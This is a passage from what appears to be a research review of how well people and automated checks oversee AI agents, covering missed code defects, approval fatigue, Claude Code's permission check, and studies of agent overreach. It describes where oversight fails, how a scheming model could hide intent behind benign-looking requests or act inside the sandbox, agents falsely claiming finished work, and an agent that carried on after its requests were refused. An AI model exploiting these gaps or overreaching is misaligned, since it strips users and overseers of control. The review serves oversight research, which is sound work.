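| Members' bills | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
| Class tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Waiting list | Kept the request listed first, not the earliest one | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
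| Equipment status | Kept the reading listed first, not the latest one | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Attendance | Left out repeat attendees who had already been to another class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Room timetable | Merged back-to-back classes into one | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |

The flaw in the room timetable was a "less than or equal to" sign where the code needed "less than". Each of these rates is rough because it comes from about a dozen people, but chance is unlikely to explain a range from 8% to 75%. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which six defects the experimenters chose.

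### Where the reviews went wrong

Dissanayake and colleagues also used participants' messages to the agent, test runs and edits to trace what they did before handing in each solution. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants checked the code beyond running the required tests. So most of the 43 misses happened despite some extra checking.

| What happened in the tasks where the flaw survived | Tasks |
|---|---|
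| The participant ran only the required tests | 6 |
| The participant made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| The participant tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the flaw but misread it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the flaw but didn't fix it | 4 |

In 29 of the 43 misses, then, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. One person, for example, mostly copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle unusual cases. People did much better once they had evidence of the flaw in front of them. This happened in 35 tasks, and they recognised the flaw in 30 of those and fixed it in 26. (They resolved two more defects without a targeted test.)

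The hard part was thinking of what to test, because the evidence often appeared only if the reviewer came up with the right example and ran it. With an approval prompt, the evidence may at least be on the screen already. One participant thought of the right example and ran it after noticing that the supplied example never mixed upper-case and lower-case letters, although the requirements mentioned them.

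People were about as likely to make extra checks in the second round (91%) as in the first (92%), but they recognised 54% of the flaws, up from 31%. Their checks also seemed better targeted, though that small change could be due to chance. Seeing their results probably helped. One participant who had failed a task without realising it concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly afterwards. Practice may also have helped, but there was no comparison group without feedback to separate the two effects.

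Reviewers at work seldom get feedback this complete. They may learn of a flaw they missed if it later causes visible problems, but a deceptive agent would have reason to avoid causing any.

### Confidence, time and skill

In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), the participant rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, participants who resolved the defect were barely more confident (4.30 on average) than those who missed it (4.12). After feedback, average confidence on the tasks with silent defects fell only slightly, from 4.17 in the first round to 4.09 in the second. A manager will therefore learn very little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

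Asking reviewers how thoroughly they checked the code might work slightly better. Participants rated their thoroughness at 4.14 on average for resolved defects and 3.49 for missed ones. But the rating was mainly useful for comparing one person's tasks with each other, because people who generally gave high ratings hadn't necessarily checked more than people who gave low ones.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of review would have caught the rest. Participants also spent a larger share of the task without typing when they resolved the defect (62%, compared with 43%), which is consistent with more reading and thinking. Eye tracking and measurements of heart activity and breathing didn't reliably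 distinguish successful reviews from the others.

Catching a mistake seems to take longer than missing one, even when the reviewer doesn't have to fix it. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers a series of AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that specify what must be true of a program's result. The programmers only had to judge whether the assertions were correct, so their times didn't include any repairs. They took 123 seconds on average to reject an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to wrongly accept one.

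The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what they would have got by guessing. Their average confidence was around 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. One assertion described a function that finds the items two lists have in common. The assertion wrongly failed when an item appeared twice in the first list, and only 10% of those who saw it noticed the error. Tests are largely made of assertions, so these results matter for anyone who relies on tests. If an agent wrote the tests as well as the code, someone has to judge the tests too.

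Kaufman and Murali also put a plain-language explanation next to most of the assertions. Overall, the explanations didn't help. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, people judged less accurately than with a complete explanation, and they were more confident than people who had no explanation. The incomplete explanations were ordinary imperfect comments, not attempts to mislead, but the result is a bad sign for reviewers who depend on an agent's own summary.

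Skill made some difference in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Beginners in Python resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages mean little, but the trend is plausible because people who know the language better should find it easier to read the code and think of a test that exposes the defect. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect in the same experiment. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence in theirs that programming experience predicted accuracy, so it would be unwise to count on an experienced reviewer.

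### After a visible failure

Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed. When a task with correct code came in between, participants resolved only 1 of 11. Seeing the failure seems to have made people more careful, but only until they saw one correct result.

However, the samples are very small, with the 11 tasks coming from six people and the 24 from 12. The two groups also faced different mixes of tasks, and some defects were much harder than others. The difference remained statistically significant after adjusting for difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive rather than conclusive.

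It is also unclear how much the failure helped in the first place. When the silent defect came before that round's visible failure, participants resolved 14 of 36, or 39%. The 50% immediately after a failure is only modestly higher, so most of the contrast comes from the 1 in 11. Even the 39% isn't a clean baseline. Everyone did both rounds in the same order, so half of those 36 tasks came after a visible failure in the previous round. (The paper gives a success rate of 40% for all silent defects that followed a failure in the same round, but 12 of 24 and 1 of 11 add up to 37%.)

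If the effect is real, it is discouraging for the review of capable agents. A third of the tasks in this experiment failed visibly, but a good agent may produce a long run of sound work between failures, so its reviewer will nearly always have just seen it succeed. Warnings can also direct a reviewer's attention, as they did in the code review experiments, but people would have to repeat them often if their effect faded this quickly.

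### If the flaw had been deliberate

The silent defects in this experiment, such as a refund that wasn't subtracted, were mistakes any programmer might make, not deliberate sabotage. But a reviewer who sees plausible code and passing tests can't tell whether there is a hidden flaw, let alone whether it is deliberate. So the tendency to check less when everything looks fine should apply to deliberate flaws too.

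Successful reviewers mostly found defects by picking a requirement and testing whether the code met it. This method may not work on an agent with a hidden aim, which could write code that meets every requirement and also does something the user didn't ask for. Testing the requirements one by one wouldn't reveal the addition.

Unrequested code can look out of place, though, so a reviewer has a better chance of noticing it than a wrong comparison sign. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of coding-agent users said that when a change contains a lot of AI-written code, they pay more attention to whether it is unnecessarily large or complex. That habit could help them catch some deliberate additions, at least when the change is short enough to read closely.

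The stakes in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues were also artificial. One participant said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more in serious work. Real reviewers might therefore do better than 39%, but they also face much longer changes than the experiment's single functions.

### Shortcuts in everyday work

Developers outside the laboratory also rely on passed tests. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, who described four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the work with it, watching it run and reviewing the result. They rarely watched it run. For production software, they usually gave the agent small tasks that took a minute or less, so it was easier to wait and review the result.

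Many of the developers reviewed the result by relying on the plan, a summary or passed tests instead of reading the code closely. One argued that with good enough tests, people could treat the code as "a complete black box". Others were far stricter. One who worked on software that other teams depended on said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line."

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair, since agents produce more code than people can read closely. But the agent writes the summary, helps write the plan and often writes the tests. If it is misaligned, the reviewer is checking its work against evidence it supplied. Tests that a person wrote and the agent can't change are a better safeguard.

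An agent's own tests are weak evidence even when nobody is being deceived. *FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents build software features in stages, and hidden tests then check the result. When an agent's own tests passed at the end of a stage, the code passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. Among different attempts at the same stage, those that ended with the agent's own tests passing succeeded only slightly more often than those that ended with them failing (52.9% versus 47.9%).

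Many developers know that an agent's claim to have finished isn't enough. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% said agents often made this claim when parts were missing or broken. Only 38% said they relied on automated tests when reviewing agents' code, while 63% said they compared the output with the requirements.

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners how likely they were to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated checks. For a change meant to reorganise code without affecting what it does, 52% said they were likely to accept it from a person and 20% from an AI. For security-sensitive code, the figures were 8% and 5%. The gap between people and AI may be exaggerated, because the question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently. Still, most of these practitioners don't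 consider passing tests enough to accept risky changes.

However, intending to check beyond the tests may not be enough. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues also knew the tests were limited and nearly always checked further, but they still missed most of the defects.

Human review of agents' code does seem to be getting more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, looked at agent-written changes that public software projects had accepted. The share with no human review was over 50% in mid-2025. By early 2026 it had fallen towards the share for changes written by people, which has stayed at about 14%. (The much higher figures in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* come from a different dataset.) But for 40% of the agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had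 set the agent to work. Agarwal and colleagues warn that independent review looks more common for agents' changes than for people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less common if not. Like that developer, the participants who missed 43 of 71 silent defects were reviewing code they had asked for.

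## Approving commands: 1,053 testers and one dangerous prompt

A reviewer can send bad code back before anyone uses it, but a command may delete files as soon as a user approves it. To see how well people screen commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it.

The result comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced in August that the automated check would replace manual approval as the default. Anthropic was justifying a product change, so it had an interest in manual approval doing badly. But the check blocked 89% of the same commands, and only a very large bias could produce a gap that wide.

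### The experiment

A research vendor recruited professional testers for what the testers believed was a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

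The sample is large enough that chance matters little, and the true rate for testers like these is probably between 12% and 16%. It's less clear whether they behaved as they would at work. They had no stake in the code, and someone who thinks of a test environment as disposable has little reason to refuse anything. But people who know they're being evaluated often take more care than usual. The article also doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

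Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers. They probably rejected some harmless prompts too, so some of the 143 may have rejected this one for reasons unrelated to the danger. Real Claude Code users reject about 3% of prompts. If the testers rejected harmless prompts equally often, they were only four or five times as likely to reject the dangerous one.

Testers did worse as their sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. That 5% is barely higher than the rate at which real users reject prompts of all kinds.

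Approval fatigue would predict this decline, but it may not explain all of it. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when to make the swap. If the vendor didn't, the later group may have included more people who click quickly, since they get through more prompts.

The early figure is arguably the more worrying one. About 83% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command after relatively few prompts, so tiredness within the session can't be the main reason people missed it. Shorter sessions might bring the catch rate back up to 17%, but there is no sign they would raise it much higher.

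### What people added to the automated check

Anthropic reports that the check alone blocked 800 of the commands and that people alone blocked 6. The rest of this table follows by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A system that stopped a command whenever either the check or the tester objected would have caught 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The check alone caught 89.0%, so the testers would have added about half a percentage point.

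The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. If they had caught these as often as they caught the others, they would have refused about 16, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people too, perhaps because they looked less alarming. A second reviewer is most useful for catching what the first one misses, so the testers added less than their own catch rate suggests.

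The check and a person get different information. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the March 2026 version, says the check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The system removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the check to a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier commands, which might contain instructions planted by an outsider. A person at an approval prompt sees the agent's description of the command, which a deceptive agent could use to reassure them.

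In the March version, a fast filter checked each action that needed a decision, and a slower stage that reasons before deciding rechecked the actions the filter flagged. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. They missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach, meaning actions beyond the task the user had given. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

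In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a pull request, and the agent might overwrite part of the project's recorded history, which the user didn't ask for.

Anthropic was more cautious in March than in August, saying that for someone who approves every action carefully, switching to the check was "arguably a regression". The August experiment suggests that such careful reviewers are rare, but it doesn't contradict the March statement, because it measured how typical testers respond to prompts, not what a careful reviewer can do.

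### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as prompts accumulate, and the usual evidence for it is how often people approve them. Users accept 93% of Claude Code prompts according to Anthropic's March article, and 97% according to its August article.

Like the 99% approval rate of OpenAI's automated check, neither figure proves much on its own, because most of the commands were probably fine.

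A better clue is that users of the same product, Claude Code, reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. In Plan Mode, the agent sets out everything it intends to do, and the user can edit, approve or reject the plan before anything happens. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* presents the mode as a response to people tuning out repeated prompts.

The 39% shows that users are willing to say no to the agent, but it isn't a catch rate either. Someone who rejects a plan has usually not discovered a danger and may just want a different approach. Users have opinions about how to do their own project, and they see a plan before any work has started. An approval prompt interrupts work already under way, often with a command that means little to them.

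Inattention can also be reasonable when dangerous prompts are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read properly, a user would spend nearly three hours reading for each chance to catch a dangerous command. The more reliable the agent is, the longer that time becomes.

Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic's August article, 62% had used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a Bash command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows some Bash commands in advance, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules are narrow, but others, like the blanket Python permissions inside OpenAI, allow almost anything. Wang and colleagues point out that such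 standing permissions reduce fatigue by silently widening what the agent can do.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. In 31, the user had seen a prompt that didn't make the effect of the command clear. A few reports involved both. Because the reports only cover cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often approval works.

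These habits may reflect a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble, which is how Anthropic interprets its own usage data. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

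That may well be a better way to catch ordinary mistakes, but it is a weak defence against a dangerous command, because a deletion can finish before anyone interrupts it. Suspicion was also not the usual reason for interrupting. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, the most common were that the user wanted to correct the agent or give it technical information (32%) and that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

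### What practitioners say they do

Software practitioners describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. In the October 2026 survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 people answered the permission questions and could choose more than one answer. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default.

A third of them also said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. One person they interviewed had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike: "So after that, I stopped caring". Another said that careful reading defeats the purpose of a fast agent if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Time pressure also made people less careful. One interviewee, however, had become more cautious after reading "horror stories"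 about agents.

Most practitioners try to save their attention for the requests that need it. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. This requires them to notice which kind of request they are looking at, and someone who is skimming may not. That would explain how people can sincerely describe such a policy and still approve a clearly dangerous command, but it is only a guess, because the survey and the experiment involved different people.

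The survey by Wu and colleagues also suggests that knowing about the danger isn't enough to make people review actions closely. Of the 203 developers, 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more unexamined approvals than others for six of the seven kinds of action.

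Developers who inspected diffs when they reviewed code were less likely to approve destructive commands, or three other kinds of sensitive action, without a close look. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but it is equally possible that people who read diffs are careful about everything.

Even refusing an agent's requests may not keep it within the user's limits. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had turned down several requests from an agent while fixing a bug. The agent eventually stopped asking and carried on with the work. It may have found a legitimate alternative, but the practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had tried to set.

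### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated check in actual use. Its researchers took sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged for review, and only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the check. "Serious" here means at least as bad as deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on. The gap also appeared at the other severity levels Anthropic tested.

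These users weren't randomly assigned to a mode. In May and June, people had to opt in to the automated check, and those who did may have had different habits or been doing less dangerous work.

Counting only flagged sessions could also make the check look more effective than it is. Suppose serious harm occurred in 60 sessions in each mode, but the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,500 sessions with the check, perhaps because blocked attempts also look suspicious. The rate of serious harm would be 6% for manual sessions and 2.4% for sessions with the check, even though the amount of harm was the same. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions were in each group, so readers can't rule this out.

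In manual mode, standing permissions also let some commands run without a prompt, so a person didn't necessarily read every command. The automated mode sets aside the broadest of these permissions, so some of the 6.3% may come from these permissions rather than from people approving the wrong thing. The experiment is much better evidence about people's decisions, because the testers and the check faced the same commands.

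### Where the check does worse

The 89% applies to commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three products' checks on a subtler problem. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose files. The correct action was to delete only the user's own.

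On requests like this, Claude Code's check approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised, a miss rate of 54%. It also blocked 19 of 52 legitimate actions. The checks in Codex and Qwen Code missed 93% and 80% of the unauthorised actions.

Most of the forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared nowhere in the request or in the results of earlier commands. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's check missed only 8% of the forbidden ones and blocked 2% of the legitimate ones.

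A person could have an advantage here, because the user who wrote the request may know that they meant their own files. Yang and colleagues didn't test human reviewers, though, and a user could apply this knowledge only if the prompt showed whose files the agent was about to delete.

Deliberate attacks are also hard to catch. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the check for Anthropic by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trębacz and colleagues say people shouldn't rely on OpenAI's equivalent against a model that schemes, because such a model can hide its intent behind a request that looks benign or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the check doesn't examine its actions.

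In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that an automated check is better than constant approval prompts, but he is concerned that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He is more concerned about prompt injection. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newest models with the check switched on, but Willison wanted more independent confirmation.

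The test is also weaker evidence about the check than it seems. Without the check, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the check had almost nothing left to stop.

Willison doubts that any such check could stop an agent from following a software package's ordinary-looking setup instructions when they lead to a malicious program. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. This has the advantage of not relying on a human or model to recognise the bad command.

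### Disguise and high-stakes commands

The dangerous command in the August experiment was not disguised. An agent trying to look harmless would avoid anything so obvious, so people who reviewed its commands as the testers did would probably catch them less than 13.6% of the time. The rate couldn't drop much further, however, because a disguise can only fool people who read the prompt, and most of the testers either didn't read it or read it without reacting. Agents may not need a disguise, since Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which people explicitly approved most of an agent's overreach.

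Real stakes could push the rate the other way. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, despite how badly people did in the study. Someone who knows they are about to change a live system and has only one command to check is in a very different position from a tester on their sixtieth prompt. In the code review experiments, telling people to look for security problems tripled the share who found at least one.

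The advice is plausible but untested, because nobody in the August study reviewed commands under those conditions. A user who follows it by switching to manual mode also loses the check and relies on their own judgement instead. On commands like the ones in the experiment, they would have to catch more than 89% to do better than the check.

Claude Code runs the check first but still involves the user in two ways. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the program goes back to asking the user, who then has good reason to be suspicious. The check's designers also intend it never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave the automated mode or run the command personally, which is much harder to do absent-mindedly than clicking "yes".

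## Everyday users supervising an assistant

The testers who refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands were reading text written for a computer. People without a technical background are more likely to get requests they can understand, such as permission to make a phone call or buy travel insurance. Yan (2026) tested how they respond in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* People who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the ones that went beyond the task and let the rest through, although the prompts described every action honestly and in plain language.

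### A day with seven unrequested actions

The 113 participants were US adults from outside the software industry. Each supervised the same simulated assistant for a day while it sorted out their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans. It proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for those goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as buying an unrequested $25 lounge pass. The assistant overreached without being hijacked by an outsider, and it didn't hide what it was doing, since each description included the data, recipient or amount involved.

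Yan compared three permission designs:

- **Approving everything.** 34 people allowed or refused all 18 actions one at a time.
- **An automated check.** 44 people decided only on the actions that a model had referred to them. The model had judged each action before the study. It allowed eight and referred ten, including all seven cases of overreach. Unlike Claude Code's check, it never blocked anything itself.
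- **Standing rules.** 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. "Ask" meant an approval prompt every time. Five necessary actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, didn't belong to any of the four kinds and ran automatically.

Standing rules are meant to fill a gap in current products. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents tend to offer an AI check as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users can't always control the check.

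### Deciding on every action

The people asked to approve every action allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, so their false alarm rate was about 6%. They were roughly ten times as likely to refuse overreach as something the task required, so most of them must have read the prompts, even though they spent only about eight seconds on each. Their catch rate falls between the worst and best results in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

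The rate is probably lower in everyday use. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, far more than users would tolerate from a real assistant, and the session was too short for much approval fatigue. Participants also got a strong hint about what to look for. Before the simulated day, they answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own, and five of these described actions the user hadn't requested. One was about an assistant looking through the user's financial accounts, "which you didn't ask it to open". Those five questions closely match six of the seven overreach actions that followed.

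On the other hand, participants had no real money or private messages at stake.

### Does helpfulness explain what people approve?

Approval rates differed widely between the seven actions, which the average does not show. The table shows how often people approved each action when prompted. The totals in the last column vary because the standing rules settled some cases without a prompt.

| Overreach action | Approving everything | Automated check | Standing rules |
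|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 37 of 44 (84%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 16 of 44 (36%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 44 (43%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
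| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 13 of 44 (30%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |

Among people who reviewed every action, 88.2% allowed the call to the airport but only 20.6% allowed the public post, probably because the call looks helpful. Confirming a flight helps the trip, whereas a public post does nothing for it and tells strangers that the user is away from home. Excluding the call, this group blocked about two-thirds of the overreach.

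Helpfulness doesn't explain the rest of the column very well, though. The same number of people, 12 of 34, approved the travel insurance, which is clearly connected to the trip, and the old work timesheet, which has nothing to do with it. Unlike the other six, the call also had little apparent downside, since it didn't spend money, delete or publish anything, or open private records. It was also the only overreach action that the opening questions hadn't warned people about.

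Some participants may also have been glad that the flight was confirmed. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it, but users are entitled to approve something they hadn't thought of. Approving such an action is therefore not always a mistake, unlike approving a command that deletes a live database. Yan didn't collect people's reasons, so we can't distinguish between these explanations from the experiment.

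Other studies do suggest that people approve what seems necessary. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, had about 200 people train an imaginary assistant to share their data. Some of its requests included data the task didn't need, and every request came with a warning that this could happen. People shared the extra data about 78% of the time when they wrongly thought it was necessary, and still did so about 38% of the time when they recognised that it wasn't.

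The sensitivity of the information also mattered. Participants withheld their social security number in 46% of the cases where the task required it. This fits Yan's finding that people were more suspicious of requests involving money or private data, even when the requests had a plausible reason.

Research on phone apps found a similar pattern before agents existed. In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), 36 people reviewed 423 access requests that apps on their phones had made. They thought 71% of the requests they would have allowed were necessary for the app's main function, and 53% of those they would have blocked were irrelevant to it.

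Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, recorded how 1,719 people responded to apps' permission requests on their own phones. People refused 15.4% of requests without an explanation and 7.1% of those with one. They were more than twice as likely to refuse a request they hadn't expected. Both differences remained after adjusting for other factors, although apps that give explanations may also be more trustworthy.

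An explanation may not need to be informative to win approval. Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025), in *The Power of Words*, showed 960 people permission requests from imaginary apps, with randomly varied wording. A specific reason, such as scanning documents, did not increase approvals significantly more than a vague statement that the app needed the permission to work correctly. But a promise not to collect or transfer personal data raised the odds of approval by 43%, though participants had no evidence that it was true. For the plainest request, that would raise a typical person's chance of approving from about 64% to 72%.

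These were phone apps asking for camera or location access, so the effect may differ in size for agents. But the same problem applies, because an agent also gives the reason for its own request, and the user often can't check that reason.

### Why standing rules did worse

People with standing rules blocked 39.6% of the overreach, those with the automated check blocked 53.9%, and those asked to approve every action blocked 59.6%. After adjustment, the rules group blocked 20 percentage points less than the group asked to approve every action, with a plausible range of 8 to 32. The difference between the rules group and the automated-check group was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

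The rules rarely settled anything. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they set, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 chose "ask" for all four kinds of action. Most of the overreach therefore came back to them as approval prompts, and they approved 66.8% of it:

| What happened to 245 overreach actions | Actions |
|---|---|
| Blocked automatically by a "never" rule | 31 |
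| Ran automatically under an "allow" rule | 15 |
| Refused at a prompt | 66 |
| Approved at a prompt | 133 |

Choosing "ask" is understandable, because blanket "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions in this study. But "ask" protects people only if they later refuse the actions that overreach. Both actions that involved private information were overreach, so "never" would not have blocked anything necessary there. Participants couldn't have known that in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask".

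It is harder to explain why they then approved so much more than the other groups. The strictest people had set "never" rules, so the prompts went to more permissive people and covered actions that people were more willing to allow. This makes the 66.8% look worse than it should, but it can't explain the low catch rate of 39.6%, which already counts everything the "never" rules blocked. Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's data can't confirm this.

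Some participants approved actions that they had said, minutes earlier, an assistant should never take on its own. The assistant asked permission for such actions 56 times, and participants approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds about the particular case, but their earlier "never" was a weak predictor of what they would do when asked.

Participants also reported feeling equally in control under all three designs, so people with the weaker protection did not sense that it was weaker. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the total time, including writing the rules, was only about 13 seconds shorter, which could be due to chance.

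With the automated check, the model referred every case of overreach to the user, but users approved 46% of them. Detecting the overreach therefore often failed to stop it.

All of this comes from one study by a single author, with a simulation that took about 11 minutes. Yan registered the main analysis in advance. The study had no formal ethics review because Yan had no access to an institutional ethics board. After randomly assigning the first participants, Yan recruited more people for the standing-rules group only. Without these later recruits, that group has only 16 people, but the result is similar. They blocked 25 points less overreach than those who approved everything, so the later recruits didn't create the gap. With so few people, though, its true size could be anywhere from 10 to 40 points.

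### Overseeing an agent on manipulative websites

In Yan's study, the assistant itself went too far, but someone else may also try to mislead both an agent and the person supervising it. Dark patterns are website designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video websites, each with one dark pattern.

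The 22 participants did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. They didn't know the study was about manipulation. For the supervised tasks, they watched recordings of Operator at work. Letting the video run counted as approval, and skipping it counted as an objection.

Averaged over the 16 tricks, people avoided the trick about 85% of the time when supervising the agent, compared with 72% when working alone. Tang and colleagues' table shows that avoidance improved in ten of the 16 tasks, stayed the same in four and got worse in two, although they say that oversight helped in 14. Each rate comes from only about 11 people, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

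Much of the improvement may also be due to the agent. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator by itself, it avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. If the recordings showed the same behaviour, someone who only watched would have avoided those 11 too. One trick that Operator avoided by itself secretly added a second pack of paper towels to the cart. Everyone overseeing Operator dealt with it, compared with only 70% of people shopping alone.

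The five tricks that Operator had referred to the user are a better test of what the person contributed:

| Trick | Avoided alone | Avoided while overseeing |
|---|---|---|
| A pre-ticked box that shares personal data with advertisers | 33% | 80% |
| A similar box with deliberately confusing wording | 45% | 82% |
| A notice that subscribing means sharing personal data | 25% | 50% |
| A demand to create an account before commenting | 40% | 25% |
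| A data-sharing clause buried in long terms and conditions | 20% | 33% |

On average, people avoided 33% of these tricks when working alone and 54% when overseeing an assistant. They did best with the two boxes, which they could refuse and still finish the task. They could avoid the other three tricks only by giving up the task. Some people thought it was normal to be required to create an account, which is another example of people accepting a familiar request without much thought.

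Supervisors often avoided a trick without noticing it, because they tended to stop the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. That is a sensible habit, but they lost nothing by skipping a video, and people would probably be slower to abandon a purchase they wanted to make.

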